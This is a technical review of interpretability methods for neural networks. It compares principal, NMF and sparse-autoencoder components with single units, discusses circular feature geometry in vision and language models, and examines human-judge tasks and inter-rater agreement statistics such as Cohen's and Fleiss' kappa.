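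A related doubt applies to the labels for InceptionV1's first layer. Dyer and Kording point out that PCA on images produces wave-like components because images are smooth. In a layer that acts directly on pixels, a principal component along which stripes become finer may therefore reflect the photographs as much as the trained filters. A researcher could test this by passing the same photographs through filters with random weights and repeating the analysis. Sampling one patch from each of a million separate photographs does rule out drift over time, which would be a risk with film frames or successive words of a text.

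Phantom oscillations can be recognised because each component has its own frequency and the lower frequencies explain more variance. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on nuclear physics data, uses this pattern to argue that the components it found are genuine. The first two components of the network's vectors for proton numbers separate even numbers from odd ones, which smooth variation would not do because it keeps neighbouring numbers together.

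### Circles and curves that networks use

A wave can also reflect something the network has learned. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observed that how often two months appear together in text depends mainly on the interval between them. They proved that a simple word-embedding model, which gives each word a vector based on such counts, must then place the months on circles. Its principal components come in sine and cosine pairs, and the two components in each pair explain equal variance. For a continuum with two ends, such as historical years, the theory predicts an open, rippling curve.

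Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, tested the prediction for the months of the year on 17 million words of Wikipedia. The first four components matched the predicted positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month labels. On the first circle, the median angle between neighbouring months was 31 degrees, compared with a predicted 30. On the second circle, which the months go round twice, the median was 66 degrees, compared with a predicted 60.

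Much the same mathematics produces phantom oscillations, so a circle in a PCA plot can't show whether the network uses the circle or the circle is only a by-product of smooth statistics. Changing the activations and watching the output can show which is true.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, did this for days and months. They first defined a feature as needing several dimensions if it is not reducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, while different dog breeds might be parts that are never active together. To test for independence, they rotated the axes and recorded the lowest mutual information between the two scores. ICA minimises the same quantity,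 so it cannot split a feature that scores high on this test into independent parts.

They grouped the directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned from GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and scored each cluster on both criteria. The clusters for days, months and years, each arranged in a circle, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component reflected how strongly the feature was active, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

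Engels and colleagues then asked three models questions such as what month comes four months after January. Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 correctly and Mistral 7B answered 125. In these two models, they moved the activation to a different point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 10 of the 144 questions correctly, so a network can contain a circle without being able to calculate with it.

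Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind. They could not tell whether such features are rare or whether their method missed them.

Attributes outside the calendar can also form curves. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, tracks the number of characters in a line of text. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to capture 95 per cent of their variance. Replacing only the part of the activation within those six dimensions changed where the model broke the line.

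In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) returned to the curve detectors in the vision model InceptionV1. They trained a model related to the sparse autoencoder that learns small blocks of directions instead of single ones. One block responded to curves at every orientation, a range that the ten curve detectors cover only collectively. As a drawn curve turned through 360 degrees, a loop completed once accounted for 59 per cent of the block's variance, a loop completed twice for 18 per cent and a loop completed three times for 12 per cent. If the first loop is circular, no single straight axis in its plane carries more than about 30 per cent of the block's variance.

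Fel and colleagues also measured how many dimensions the blocks use in DINOv3, a more recent vision network. Even when they allowed each block 16 dimensions, the average block used about three. If that is typical of visual concepts, a list of separate axes will often split one concept across several rows.

Researchers disagree about whether these shapes are the network's basic features. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a competing explanation by Prieto and colleagues, who built a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) supports the same view with twelve month features from a sparse autoencoder. It applies PCA only to how strongly each feature activates, ignoring the features' directions, and the curved shape still emerges. It does the same for colours with eight features,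 although the features were picked by exploratory inspection.

In the eight-unit example, the same activations can be described as eight units with one preferred angle each, or as a circle of angles. The first description suggests eight labels and the second suggests one, so the shape alone can't settle how many labels to use.

### What a line can still do

Every smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range. A 20-degree range of bar angles covers 40 degrees of the circle, and that arc departs from a straight line by at most 6 per cent of the radius. An axis fitted to bars between 35 and 55 degrees could accurately be labelled "angle" within that range.

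A line can be good for predicting an attribute even where moving along it is a bad way to produce that attribute. Gurnee and colleagues could predict the character count from a single direction in activation space with an R² of 0.985, so the prediction accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variance in the counts. They argue that the model could not easily store the count on that line alone, because keeping 150 counts far enough apart to tell neighbours from each other would require the longest vectors to be enormously longer than the shortest. The direction also leaves the curve, so a row of images made along it would soon show activations that no text produces.

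"Horizontal against vertical" accurately describes the first component in the bar example, and it correctly implies that both diagonals have middling scores. The label "angle" would have earned a tick in the 2020 test, but a judge who wrote it would predict that the score keeps changing in one direction as the bar turns, which is wrong for half of the circle.

PCA finds the right plane in that example, and Engels and colleagues still call their circles linear in the sense that each lies within a small flat subspace. The mistake is to inspect the plane one axis at a time. *Universal prediction of cell-cycle position using transfer learning* uses both axes together, in a simulation where the activity of genes rises and falls in cosine waves with different peaks. PCA arranges the simulated cells in a ring, whatever their order in the data, and the angle around the ring gives each cell's position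 in the cycle.

The same could be done with images by plotting the scores of two components with nearly equal variances against each other and looking for a ring with an empty middle. If 32 targets were spaced evenly around the ring, the bar would turn by 5.6 degrees from one target to the next, and real bars could produce every target. Sixteen components make 120 pairs, but only those with nearly equal variances would need checking.

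This works less well when a curve needs six dimensions or when two circular attributes combine. Two independent circles form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which has no single ring to follow. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) distinguishes such shapes by their Betti numbers, which count the different kinds of holes in a cloud of points. It trained 100 copies of each of several small network designs to add numbers on a clock face. Most designs formed discs in their first layer, while one formed a torus. These counts don't depend on which axes the researcher chooses, but they don't give a judge a picture to examine.

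### What nonlinear methods gain and lose

A method that can follow a bend needs fewer coordinates. Dyer and Kording give the example of points that trace the outline of a dinosaur. PCA finds two dimensions and does not show that the points lie along one curve. Isomap, which measures distances along the data instead of straight across the gaps, would describe the whole outline with one coordinate. For the half circle of bars, such a method could return one coordinate that follows angle, with no second component for the bend.

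The full circle of orientations is harder, because no single continuous coordinate can give every orientation a different value. Bars at 1 and 179 degrees look almost the same, but an axis running from 0 to 180 degrees would put them at opposite ends. LLE applied to evenly spaced points on the circle again returns cos 2θ and sin 2θ, with equal eigenvalues, because every point has the same arrangement of neighbours.

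A method that follows bends does not find a unique coordinate. If one coordinate follows a curve, so does its cube or any other strictly increasing function of it. The images stay in the same order, so the label may still fit, but the attribute would change at a different rate across evenly spaced points.

A nonlinear method that looks for two independent attributes can find axes that each mix both, so a label naming only one attribute would be wrong. Suppose the attributes are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. Plot them against each other and rotate every point about the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre. The density at each distance stays the same, so the two new coordinates are also independent bell curves, but each now mixes both attributes. The same argument applies to other continuous attributes, because a nonlinear method can first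 stretch each one into a bell curve. Independence can identify the sources in linear ICA, but it is never enough by itself when the method can bend the axes.

Extra assumptions can narrow the choice. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that, for nearby values of a feature, the cosine similarity of their activation vectors falls as the distance between the values grows. If that holds, distances along the curve carry information about the attribute, and a method can use them to set the scale of its coordinate. Isomap relies on a similar idea, and its result depends on how well those distances match the attribute.

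Dyer and Kording warn that the assumptions can also create structure. For example, jPCA, which looks for rotation in recordings of brain activity, can find rotation where there is none. Contrastive methods learn a map from pairs of inputs that the researcher has labelled similar or different, so their results depend on those labels. If the researcher labelled rotated copies of a patch as similar, the map would ignore angle.

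## Components compared with single neurons

A researcher can skip dimensionality reduction and inspect a layer one unit at a time. Single units need no fitting, and they do not change with the sample of photographs. Components are worth the extra work only if they account for more of what the layer does or are easier to interpret.

Dey and colleagues turned these two requirements into standards. An explanation is complete if it accurately reflects what the network does, and interpretable if people can understand it. These standards can conflict. The equation for a layer is complete, but hardly anyone could tell from it what the layer detects. A display of a few striking units is easy to read but may leave out most of the layer.

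Dey and colleagues applied both standards to principal components and single units in every layer of AlexNet. Dey first made the comparison in the 2021 thesis, and the group published it in 2025 in a rewritten version of their 2020 paper.

### How much variance a few axes carry

Their first measure of completeness is the share of a layer's activation variance that the top k axes account for, with components and units each ranked by variance. In fc1, AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 42 principal components account for 80 per cent of the variance, whereas it takes 2,782 of the layer's 4,096 units to reach the same share.

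Components were bound to win this comparison. Take any k perpendicular directions of length 1 in a layer of c units. Their variances add up to

w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + w_cλ_c

where the λs are the variances of the principal components, largest first. Each weight w measures how much of that component's direction lies within the space that the k directions span. A weight is always between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to k. The total is therefore largest when the k largest λs each have a weight of 1, which happens when the directions span the same space as the top k components. Single units are one possible set of perpendicular directions, so they can tie with PCA but never beat it. In the earlier two-unit layer with hidden sources, the first unit carries 67 per cent of the variance and the first principal component 87 per cent.

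Only the size of the gap is informative. If all the units in fc1 had the same variance, it would take 3,277 of them to account for 80 per cent of the total, so picking the most variable units reduces the number only slightly. If the units were also uncorrelated, PCA would need about 3,277 components too. Because 42 components are enough, the units must rise and fall together in a fairly small number of patterns, and someone who studied the units separately would keep finding the same ones.

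Some of this shared movement may come from the smoothness of the photographs rather than training. Repeating the count on AlexNet with random weights would show how much.

The figure of 2,782 also overstates how many units are needed to account for 80 per cent of the variance in fc1, because it counts only each unit's own variance, and correlated units predict one another. In the two-unit layer, the best linear prediction of the second unit from the first recovers half of the second unit's variance, which raises the first unit's share from 67 to 83 per cent, close to the component's 87. A well-chosen subset of fc1 might similarly reach 80 per cent with far fewer than 2,782 units, though PCA would still need no more axes than the subset has units.

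### What happens when the axes are removed

For their second measure, Dey and colleagues removed axes one after another, starting with the highest variance, and tracked the network's accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers, removing the top components lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of top units.

PCA components could have done worse than single neurons in this test, because PCA selects directions only by how widely activations vary, and later layers may not use a direction that varies a great deal. In the toy layer of edges, the difference axis carries 71 per cent of the variance. If the rest of the network used only contrast, which the sum axis carries, removing the difference axis would not reduce accuracy. The AlexNet result is therefore evidence that later layers do use the high-variance components. The result held in most layers but not all, which shows that it was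 not guaranteed.

However, the two removals take out different amounts of variance. Removing 42 components from fc1 takes out 80 per cent of the variance, while removing 42 typical units takes out a little over 1 per cent, since the 2,782 units average 0.03 per cent each. Removing the components should therefore harm the network's performance more, even if components had no special role.

A fairer comparison would remove the same amount of variance each time, for example by removing 42 components or 2,782 units. If accuracy fell equally, components would hold the variance more compactly than units but would not better identify which variance matters. If accuracy fell more when components were removed, that would show that the network relies on them more than their variance alone explains.

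### Telling an ordered row from a shuffled one

To measure interpretability, Dey and colleagues showed 22 judges two rows of image patches for the same component or unit. One row was in order along the axis and the other was shuffled. The judges had to pick the row that changed coherently from left to right. On average, they were more accurate for components than for units in every layer, and the gap was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected ones. Dey and colleagues call components "significantly more interpretable than neurons" in the published abstract, but they restrict their advice against using units to networks like AlexNet.

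They reason that judges who cannot tell which row is random cannot have understood the axis. That is convincing, but a judge who can tell may not have understood it either. The patches might become steadily darker, busier and greener, and a judge could see the progression without knowing which of these changes the axis follows. A judge might also reject the shuffled row because of one abrupt jump, without considering the attribute. The task measures coherence and does not require judges to name the attribute.

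Components may also score higher because their rows cover more distance in activation space. In fc1, the 42 components have on average 66 times the variance of the 2,782 units, so their scores spread about eight times as widely, and a row from the lowest to the highest score would be about eight times as long. The gap is probably smaller for the high-variance units that Dey and colleagues studied, but a longer row is still likely to show a more obvious change.

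Nearest-patch matching adds to the difference, because it may barely show the intended change on an axis with little variance. For a unit in fc1, the target has that unit far from its average and the 4,095 others exactly at theirs. Few real patches come close to this target, because the units tend to vary together. Some units may therefore have scored badly because the pictures did not show what they respond to.

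A researcher could separate these effects by adding lower-ranked components with the same variance as a typical unit. If judges found these components as hard to order as the units, the advantage of the top components would come from their variance. Random axes with the same variance as the top components would be harder to find, because a random direction in fc1 is unlikely to vary that much. Stretching a random axis until its row is as long as a top component's would mostly produce targets that no patch matches.

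### Photographs that activate a unit or a component

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared single neurons with NMF components instead of principal components. Judges saw the photographs that activate an axis most strongly. This comparison is fairer to single neurons because ranking photographs does not depend on how widely an axis varies and needs no artificial target.

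The researchers took 80 units from each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, and paired each unit with a component. For each unit, they collected the 300 photographs that activated it most, recorded the whole layer's activations and used NMF to reduce them to ten components. They kept the component that was strongest in the most photographs. If the unit responds to several unrelated things, this component should capture the most common of them.

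Judges chose between two new photographs, in a task adapted from Borowski and colleagues. For reference, they saw nine strongly activating photographs on the right and nine contrasting ones on the left. Each judge completed 40 trials, either all on units or all on components. Colin and colleagues recruited 481 people over three experiments and analysed the responses of the 392 who passed their checks. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

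| Experiment | Judges | Single units | NMF components | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 133 | 78.8 ± 1.5 | 83.5 ± 1.4 | 4.7 |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 130 | 76.2 ± 1.6 | 85.1 ± 1.4 | 8.9 |
| VGG16, matched categories | 129 | 77.1 ± 1.6 | 81.5 ± 1.5 | 4.4 |

Judges in Borowski and colleagues' test could match objects without identifying the feature. If a unit responds to fish scales, for example, a judge can pick the new photograph of a fish without noticing the scales, or reject the other photograph because it shows a dog. To prevent this, Colin and colleagues matched the categories in their second and third experiments, choosing weakly activating photographs with the same ImageNet labels as the strongly activating ones. Where they found too few, they used broader categories. This worked for all but one unit, which they dropped.

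With the shortcut reduced, the gap in ResNet50 almost doubled. The exact increase is uncertain because different people took part in each experiment, but the shortcut evidently did not produce the components' advantage. It may have hidden part of that advantage by helping judges on trials where a unit's photographs had little else in common.

Scores were good in both conditions. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) had already used the task to test 767 single units from nine networks, and judges who saw photographs chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell sharply when the two new photographs had less extreme activations. Colin and colleagues drew their strongly activating examples from the top 150 photographs, so their scores also come from the extremes. A component that looks coherent at the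 extremes might not look coherent over the rest of its range, which a tuning dimension has to cover.

Dey and colleagues saw no meaningful change along any NMF axis in their 2020 experiments, and it is still unclear why. Colin and colleagues' judges did well with NMF components when they saw ranked photographs, which fits the suspicion that the earlier failure came from the way the images were matched to their targets. This doesn't settle the matter, because Colin and colleagues applied NMF to 300 photographs chosen for one unit, and mostly in much deeper layers.

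A coherent component may also account for only a small part of a unit's behaviour. The judges saw only one of ten components. If a unit responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, a component that isolates the cat faces will be easier to recognise than the unit but will leave out the cars. To check that they had not swapped important units for unimportant components, Colin and colleagues estimated how sensitive the network's decisions were to each. They found no significant difference in ResNet50, and in VGG16 the components mattered slightly more. This check does not show how much of a unit's behaviour each component accounts for.

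In both networks, components became easier to recognise in deeper layers (correlation with depth: 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16). For single units, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. In 2020, Dey and colleagues studied only the first two layers, where single units may already do nearly as well as components.

Colin and colleagues name three limits. They checked the trials by hand and judged that their control had removed only part of the shortcut. They fitted NMF separately to the photographs that most activated each unit, so components fitted to a whole layer might behave differently. They also tested only two networks.

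### A baseline above chance

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), part of the same group, measured in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* how well judges do in the two-choice task without seeing what an axis responds to. They replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the exact middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These carry almost no information about the unit, yet judges scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Judges still saw the weakly activating photographs and could use them to rule out one of the two answers.

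This changes how scores from different networks compare. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 above its own, so ViT-B/32 now comes out ahead. Comparing units with components inside one network is safer, but only if elimination helps equally with both, and the control tested only single units. The second experiment on ResNet-50 is somewhat reassuring because making elimination harder widened the gap between units and components.

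The 2026 study then replaced the two-choice task with two others in which judges could not succeed by eliminating a wrong answer. In one, judges saw what activated a feature and clicked where they expected it to respond in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words, and a model that compares text with images scored how well each description fitted the feature's strongest examples. Colin and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders in six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

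On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a transformer trained on labelled photographs (ViT-B) scored 86. The four foundation models, networks pretrained for general use, scored lower: 79.7 for CLIP, 79.6 for DINOv3, 71.4 for SigLIP and 71.0 for DINOv2. They also scored below ViT-B on the descriptions. Judges were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though they were worst at predicting where those features would respond.

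The study didn't test single units, so it can't show whether the features are easier to read. It does show that leaving the neuron basis doesn't guarantee readable axes, since the same method gave clearer features in some networks than in others. The best predictor of a network's score on the clicking task was how concentrated its features' responses were. Networks whose features responded to small regions scored higher (a rank correlation of 0.91), perhaps because a small region gives a judge something definite to look at.

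Colin and colleagues also conclude that readability is unrelated to a network's performance, but this is hard to establish with six networks. The correlation between clicking scores and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which is not statistically significant, but a real trade-off remains possible.

### Why random mixtures do worse than units

An older paper, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), seems to contradict all of this. Using Broden, the collection of images with marked concepts, it found that single units matched human concepts much better than mixtures of units did.

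For each unit, Bau and colleagues found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of image positions. They then compared the regions above the threshold with the regions where people had marked a concept. The unit's score for that concept was the area the two sets of regions shared, divided by the total area they covered. A unit counted as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if that score was above 0.04, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

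Network Dissection tested whether single units match concepts better than other directions in a layer do. It rotated the axes of the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, so that each new axis was a random mixture of all 256 units. The rotated axes detected 80 per cent fewer concepts than the units, and in partial rotations the number fell as the rotation grew.

The rotation loses no information, because a later layer can undo it and produce the same output. If most directions matched recognisable concepts, the rotation would have replaced some concepts with others and left the number about the same. Bau and colleagues concluded that training had aligned the units with concepts, which contradicted Szegedy and colleagues' earlier finding that random combinations of units were as easy to interpret as single units.

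The rotation test is not evidence against components that a method has chosen. PCA also rotates the axes, but to one particular position. In the toy layer of edges, a rotation by 45 degrees separates contrast from most of the effect of tilt, while a rotation by 20 degrees leaves both axes mixed. With 256 units, a random rotation is practically certain to leave the axes mixed. Units that score better than random mixtures may therefore still score worse than well-chosen ones.

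Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, found both effects in one layer. They replaced human judges with an index, the average similarity between the five images that activate a direction most, as measured by another image network. They found that this similarity measure matched Zimmermann and colleagues' human data reasonably well only in early layers, so they concentrated on a 256-unit early layer of a ResNet50.

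They then added together the activations of each possible pair of units and compared the index of the sum with that of the better unit. Most sums scored worse, as the rotation test would suggest, but a good fraction scored better. The units with the highest scores had the least to gain from being paired, and tended to lose the most when paired indiscriminately.

K-means sorts activation vectors into groups and uses the centre of each group as a direction. These directions scored higher than single units and than directions from PCA, ICA, NMF and a sparse autoencoder. They still scored higher than single units when a program had to choose between images with less extreme activations. Klindt and colleagues found a similar advantage over single recording sites in the visual cortex of monkeys.

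The index is probably biased towards K-means. K-means groups images that produce similar activations in an early layer, and the index gives higher scores to directions whose top images a similar kind of network represents similarly. The improvement was largest when Klindt and colleagues measured similarity by average colour alone. They also found a gap between units and K-means directions in untrained networks, so at least part of the advantage does not depend on learned features. The studies of AlexNet, ResNet50 and VGG16 do not rule out that this is also true of PCA and NMF.

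The components that Colin and colleagues tested in 2024 were a long way from random mixtures. They measured how closely a component d, in a layer of p units, lines up with a single unit:

(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of d's entries and ‖d‖₂ is its length. The measure is 1 for a single unit and 0 for an equal mixture of all units. The components averaged 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 256 units, a component that draws equally on 100 units and ignores the rest would score 0.40, while a random direction would score about 0.22. Some of this difference arises because NMF tends to produce components with many entries near zero. Still, the components that judges found easier than units are partly aligned with individual units, and a random rotation would destroy that alignment.

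The lower figure for ResNet50 suggests that it spreads its features over more units, which Colin and colleagues take as a sign of greater superposition. This would also explain why the choice of axes changed their comparison of the two networks. Judges did better on ResNet50 than on VGG16 when shown components (85.1 against 81.5 per cent), but there was no significant difference when they were shown single units.

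Bau and colleagues' score also differs from the later tasks in that it counts how many different concepts a whole set of axes detects, whereas judges score axes one at a time and usually see the most important ones. PCA could do well with judges if its first few components are coherent, but still detect fewer concepts than the units if hundreds of later components are muddled. Running *Network Dissection* on all 256 principal components of the scene network would test this.

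### The case for the neuron basis

The rotation test is one reason to keep studying single units, and the way networks apply nonlinear functions is another. Moving along a component changes many units at once, but the function applies to each unit separately, and each reaches its threshold at a different point. The layer's next step is therefore harder to describe for a component than for a single unit. Klindt and colleagues add that when only one unit is active, it has to represent the input by itself. They found that units that were often active while the others were silent tended to score higher on their index.

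Recent evidence in favour of single units comes from testing how few of them are needed to explain a language model's behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They looked for a circuit, a set of units that produces the behaviour almost unaided. To test a circuit, they fixed everything outside it at its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. They also fixed the circuit instead and checked that the preference disappeared.

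About 200 units were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Sparse autoencoder features did no better for circuits of the same size, although a main reason for training sparse autoencoders was to avoid using the neuron basis.

Arora and colleagues credit two changes for this result. Each block of the model expands its input into a large set of hidden units, applies a nonlinear function to each one and then compresses the result with a matrix. Earlier comparisons had used the compressed outputs as the "neurons", which no nonlinear function acts on individually. Switching to the hidden units made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each unit's contribution closed the remaining gap. It replaces the nonlinear steps with linear ones fitted to the current input.

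The first change does not undermine the AlexNet results. Dey and colleagues recorded units that a nonlinear function acts on directly, so the neuron basis had the advantage it lacked in the earlier language-model studies.

Arora and colleagues also point out that a learned basis only approximates the original activations and leaves an error that nobody can interpret. The same applies to PCA when a researcher keeps 42 components and discards the other 20 per cent of the variance. Keeping every component loses nothing, but it leaves as many axes to inspect as there are units.

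They report no results for principal components or from human judges, and their subject–verb agreement task is narrow, built from four sentence patterns. A small circuit can also be hard to interpret, because two hundred units may be enough to control a verb even if each responds to a dozen unrelated things in other sentences. Dey and colleagues looked for the axes that best summarise everything a layer does over a million photographs, and components can do this better than single units even if each particular behaviour depends on a few units.

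To study readability, Arora and colleagues traced how a related model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For most of a set of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single unit switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The circuit for the Dallas question contained 257 units, each with an automatically written description. Arora and colleagues selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups altered the model's top answer in ways that fitted the groups' names.

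They chose the 23 units based on their descriptions, so the example shows that some units in the circuit are readable, but not how many. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily, and suggest grouping related units, which would again mean studying combinations.

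## Whether judges agree on what an axis shows

A judge can order patches or match photographs without naming what the pictures have in common. But Dey and colleagues' procedure ends with a judge labelling the axis, and another judge might choose a different label. Agreement is the degree to which judges give the same axis the same label.

Judges may give different labels to a coherent axis. If its patches become darker, busier and greener together, one judge may write "brightness", another "texture" and a third "foliage". Judges can also agree when an axis shows no pattern, if they all write "nothing", and they can agree on a wrong label, such as "clock" for a curve detector.

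### What each task measures

Free naming is closest to what Dey and colleagues did. It allows answers the researcher did not expect, but someone then has to decide whether "foliage" and "plants" count as the same label. Judges also need a way to decline, or they may invent a name for a meaningless axis. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) told people to write "no pattern" if they could not name a set of images.

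A quicker version is to show judges a finished label and ask whether they accept it. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) did this for four sets of images, and the only suggested change came from an expert in the subject. The labels may have been good, but people also tend to accept a plausible label they are shown, so their acceptance is much weaker evidence than if they had thought of the same label independently.

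Judges' answers are easy to compare when they choose from a list. In *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023), 20 or 30 people picked phrases from a fixed vocabulary to describe each visual concept that a network had learned. The study measured agreement as the share of pairs of people whose answers matched exactly. It also compared the answers given for different concepts. This check is useful because people who chose "wing" for everything would agree perfectly without telling any concepts apart. If the list contains only broad categories, judges can also choose the same one for different reasons. For example, one person who chooses "semantic" may be thinking of food and another of kitchens.

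Ratings also don't show whether judges agree on what a concept means. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how consistent and how clear the meaning of a text concept was. Two judges can both give a 5 with different meanings in mind, so ratings measure how coherent a concept seems. These judges also saw a written summary of each concept, which may have made the examples look more consistent.

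In an odd-one-out test, judges try to pick the item that does not belong. They do not have to name the concept, and the chance level is known. *CRAFT* (2022), which uses NMF to find concepts in an image network, showed people five image crops, one of them from a different concept. People picked the odd crop 61 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on the condition, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But a correct pick does not show which pattern the judge used. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* gives an example in which the odd image is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. Two judges could pick it for different reasons and then name the concept differently.

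### Correcting for chance

Judges who choose from a short list will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two judges, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of axes on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each judge assigned labels at random but used each label at the same rate as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

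Suppose that two judges label 100 axes as "semantic", "visual", "both" or "neither", where "neither" means that they see no pattern:

| Judge 1 | Judge 2: semantic | Judge 2: visual | Judge 2: both | Judge 2: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Visual | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Neither | 4 | 4 | 4 | 58 |

The two judges agree on 64 of the 100 axes. Each judge used "neither" 70 times and the three other labels 10 times each, so they would be expected to agree on 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 52 per cent of the axes by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.64 − 0.52)/0.48, or 0.25. At least one judge saw a pattern in 42 of the axes, but they gave the same label to only six of those. If each judge had used every label 25 times, chance agreement would have been 25 per cent, and kappa would have been 0.52 for the same 64 per cent agreement.

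Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. It takes the share of pairs of judges who agree on each axis, averages it across the axes, and compares the result with the sum of the squared shares of all the labels. Pairs agree less often than the size of a majority suggests. If 8 of 11 judges choose "visual", 73 per cent of judges are in the majority, but only 51 to 56 per cent of pairs agree, depending on how the other three vote.

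Kappa depends on the mix of axes being judged, so values from different studies are hard to compare. The basic version treats all disagreements alike, although "semantic" is closer to "both" than to "neither". Weighted versions count smaller disagreements less heavily.

### Dimensions from 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. To find out which properties different networks share, they extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 models and had people label a sample.

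They did not apply NMF to the activations directly. For each model, they took the activation vectors that 22,248 photographs of objects produced in the last layer before the output. They then calculated the similarity of every pair of photographs i and j:

Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. Symmetric NMF then looks for a matrix W, with no negative entries, that minimises

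½‖S − WWᵀ‖²

Each column of W is a dimension. It contains a loading for every photograph, a number that measures how strongly the photograph belongs to the dimension. Two photographs are similar if they have high loadings on the same dimensions.

Like an LLE coordinate, such a dimension is a list of values for the sampled photographs, not a direction in activation space. Rotating the layer's axes would not change it. Results for these dimensions may therefore not hold for components of the activations.

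To find out which dimensions recur across models, Mahner and colleagues matched the dimensions of each pair of models one to one, so that their loadings agreed as closely as possible. A dimension's universality score is its average match across the other 161 models, corrected for chance. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54.

They then sorted all 8,100 dimensions into 1,059 clusters and had people label one dimension from each cluster. For each dimension, judges saw the 64 photographs with the highest loadings, at most one per kind of object. They chose "semantic" if the photographs shared an object or concept, "visual" if they shared a property such as colour, texture or shape, "both", or "neither".

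Among the dimensions that rarely recur, 78 per cent were labelled "neither", compared with 4 per cent of those that recur most. "Semantic" and "both" together made up 80 per cent of the labels for the most universal dimensions, while the share of "visual" hardly changed with universality.

### How far the judges agreed

Mahner and colleagues assigned eight judges to each dimension, then excluded those who failed an attention check, leaving 432 of 570 judges. Each judge labelled 15 dimensions, which gives an average of about six votes per dimension. The four dimensions printed as examples have between 9 and 11 votes, so either the votes were spread unevenly or some dimensions received extra ones.

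On average, a judge chose the majority label 65 per cent of the time. When the researchers split a dimension's judges into two halves at random, the halves chose the same label in 57 per cent of splits for the median dimension and 55 per cent on average. The figures depend heavily on the label:

| Majority label | Judges who chose it | Halves that agreed (median) | What dissenting judges chose |
|---|---|---|---|
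| Neither | 72% | 77% | Not reported |
| Visual | about 63% | 49% | "Neither" in 43% of cases |
| Semantic | about 63% | 43% | Not reported |
| Both | 57% | 35% | "Semantic" in 44%, "visual" in 42% |

Judges agreed most about the dimensions in which they saw nothing. For a typical dimension in which they saw something, two halves of the group gave different labels more than half the time.

Mahner and colleagues write that the "ratings were reliable", but they report no kappa, without which the 65 per cent is hard to judge. They also do not say whether a judge's own vote counts towards the majority. If six people chose among four labels at random, each would match the most common label 47 per cent of the time with their own vote included, but only 25 per cent of the time if only the other five votes counted.

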